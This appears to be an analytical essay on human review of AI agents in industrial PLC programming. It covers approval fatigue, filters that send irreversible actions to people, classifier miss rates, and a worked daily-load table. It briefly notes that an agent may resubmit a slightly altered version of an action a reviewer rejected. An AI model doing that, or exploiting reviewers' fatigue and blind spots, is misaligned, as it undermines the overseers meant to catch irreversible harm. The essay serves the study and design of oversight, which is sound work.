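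*Vendor-Aware Industrial Agents* (Kersting, Rummel and Benndorf, 2025) cites these interviews as evidence of the gap between research on PLC code and its use in industry. They are weak evidence for this, because only one of the 13 practitioners worked in process automation, and that person's system formatted contracts. The concern about data is real, however. The paper reports that Mitsubishi Electric and its customers don't trust cloud providers with their code. In a test with 100 tasks, a small model that can run on an engineering laptop produced code that compiled for 86%, compared with 87% for GPT-5 in the cloud. Keeping code private therefore need not prevent adoption, at least if the code only has to compile.

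The newer sources describe early use. *Recent Advances in PLC Programming Using Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models* (Mező and Jacsó, 2026) describes the field as exploratory research and cautious implementation. Tu and colleagues, who built SemaPLC, report that agents cut PLC development time by 45% on average in their internal projects. One practitioner there received an urgent order the day before a holiday and finished all the programs in one day, ready for commissioning afterwards. Review is likely to suffer under such deadlines. Salerno and colleagues, who interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, found that time pressure affects how closely people check an agent's work.

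Kersting and Benndorf (2026), in *From Code Generator to Engineering Companion*, connected an assistant to a machine that sorts metal discs. An engineer has to start each compilation and confirm each download to the PLC. Whether engineers notice faults at that point is unknown. Kersting and Benndorf point out that evaluations of such assistants don't yet measure the mental effort of using them, and their own quantitative evaluation is still to come.

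Manufacturing research has a similar gap. *Human-in-the-loop and large language models in smart manufacturing*, a 2026 scoping review by Sadeqi Bajestani, Mun and Kim, maps the existing research and finds that most approaches deal inadequately with human oversight and real-time validation. It defines "human in the loop" as the explicit and continuous involvement of people in a system's perception, decisions and control. A person could satisfy that definition without ever refusing anything. The review proposes a structure that combines people, models, machines and verification, but describes it as a way to organise research, not a validated framework.

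People can also want human control without having it. In *The Illusion of Relief* (2026), a survey of 44 software practitioners, 39 agreed that people should keep control of final decisions, but only 23 agreed that experts individually review the output.

### A day with 1,000 actions

Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions a day, of which 0.8% are irreversible, as in Anthropic's sample. A filter sends every irreversible action to a person and also wrongly flags 5% of the rest. The person then receives at most

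8 + 0.05 × 992 = 57.6

or about 58 actions. The table compares this with approving everything, and with a filter that has the error rates of Anthropic's two-stage classifier. (Anthropic measured its 17% miss rate on overeager actions, so applying it to irreversible ones is only an illustration.)

| Arrangement | Actions a person reviews per day | Time for each in an eight-hour day | Irreversible actions that reach nobody |
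|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everything | 1,000 | 29 seconds | 0 |
| Filter with 5% false alarms and no misses | 58 | 8 minutes | 0 |
| Filter with 0.4% false alarms and 17% misses | 11 | 45 minutes | 1.4 |

The first filter cuts the number of actions a person has to review by 94% and still sends them every irreversible one. About one in seven of the actions it sends is irreversible, compared with one in 125 when the person sees everything, so the reviewer has more reason to look closely. But the reviewer still gets 58 prompts in one sitting, and Anthropic's testers caught only 5% of dangerous commands after 50 prompts. Splitting the prompts between two reviewers or two separate sessions would be safer.

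The second filter gives the reviewer plenty of time, but about ten irreversible actions a week go ahead without review. That may be acceptable for emails. For valves and cutters, the owner should accept more false alarms or use fixed rules that send every type of irreversible action to a person.

The saving also depends heavily on the share of irreversible actions being as low as 0.8%. If half of the actions were irreversible, as they could easily be in a machine shop, the first filter would send 525 of the 1,000 to a person. Reviewing actions one at a time makes little sense there, so the operator has to review the whole program before the job starts.

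### Whether approval is only a formality

Critics of human review argue that approval soon becomes a formality, and the evidence supports them when people review a steady stream of one-line commands. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that the AI companies Anthropic and Perplexity both identify approval fatigue as a core vulnerability.

Defenders of review reply that it works when it is rare, when the reviewer has the necessary information, and when the reviewer can refuse. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents, 13 times the rate for single commands. This shows that people read plans and object to them, but it doesn't measure how often they catch problems, because many of those users probably just wanted a different design. The rover drivers who changed Claude's route on Mars met all three conditions. They had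 only two drives to review and better images than the model had, and they could refuse a route because the rover could wait.

Showing fewer approval prompts isn't enough on its own, since the testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session. Giving reviewers better information probably matters more. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most approval prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line, while file edits and whole plans get more informative formats, such as a comparison of old and new text. Before approving a PLC program, an engineer could watch it respond to a simulated sensor failure. *AI-Generated Code*, an article on the trade site Control.com, recommends the design reviews and acceptance tests that engineers already use for human-written programs.

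Reviewers find it harder to reject a proposal when doing so would cause disruption. An engineer on duty will feel pressure to accept a new program if rejecting it would leave a production line idle until morning, so the old program has to remain ready to run. Salerno and colleagues also recommend that tools distinguish between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach. Otherwise the agent may propose a slightly different version of what the reviewer just rejected.

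The defenders' case is plausible, but none of these studies tests the three conditions together, and none of the experiments took place in a plant. An owner can test the plant's reviewers by occasionally adding a change with a known fault to their queue, marked so that the gate will never send it to a machine. If the reviewers catch only two of 20 such changes, a second signature is unlikely to help much, and the owner should first adjust how many changes they receive and what they can see of each one.
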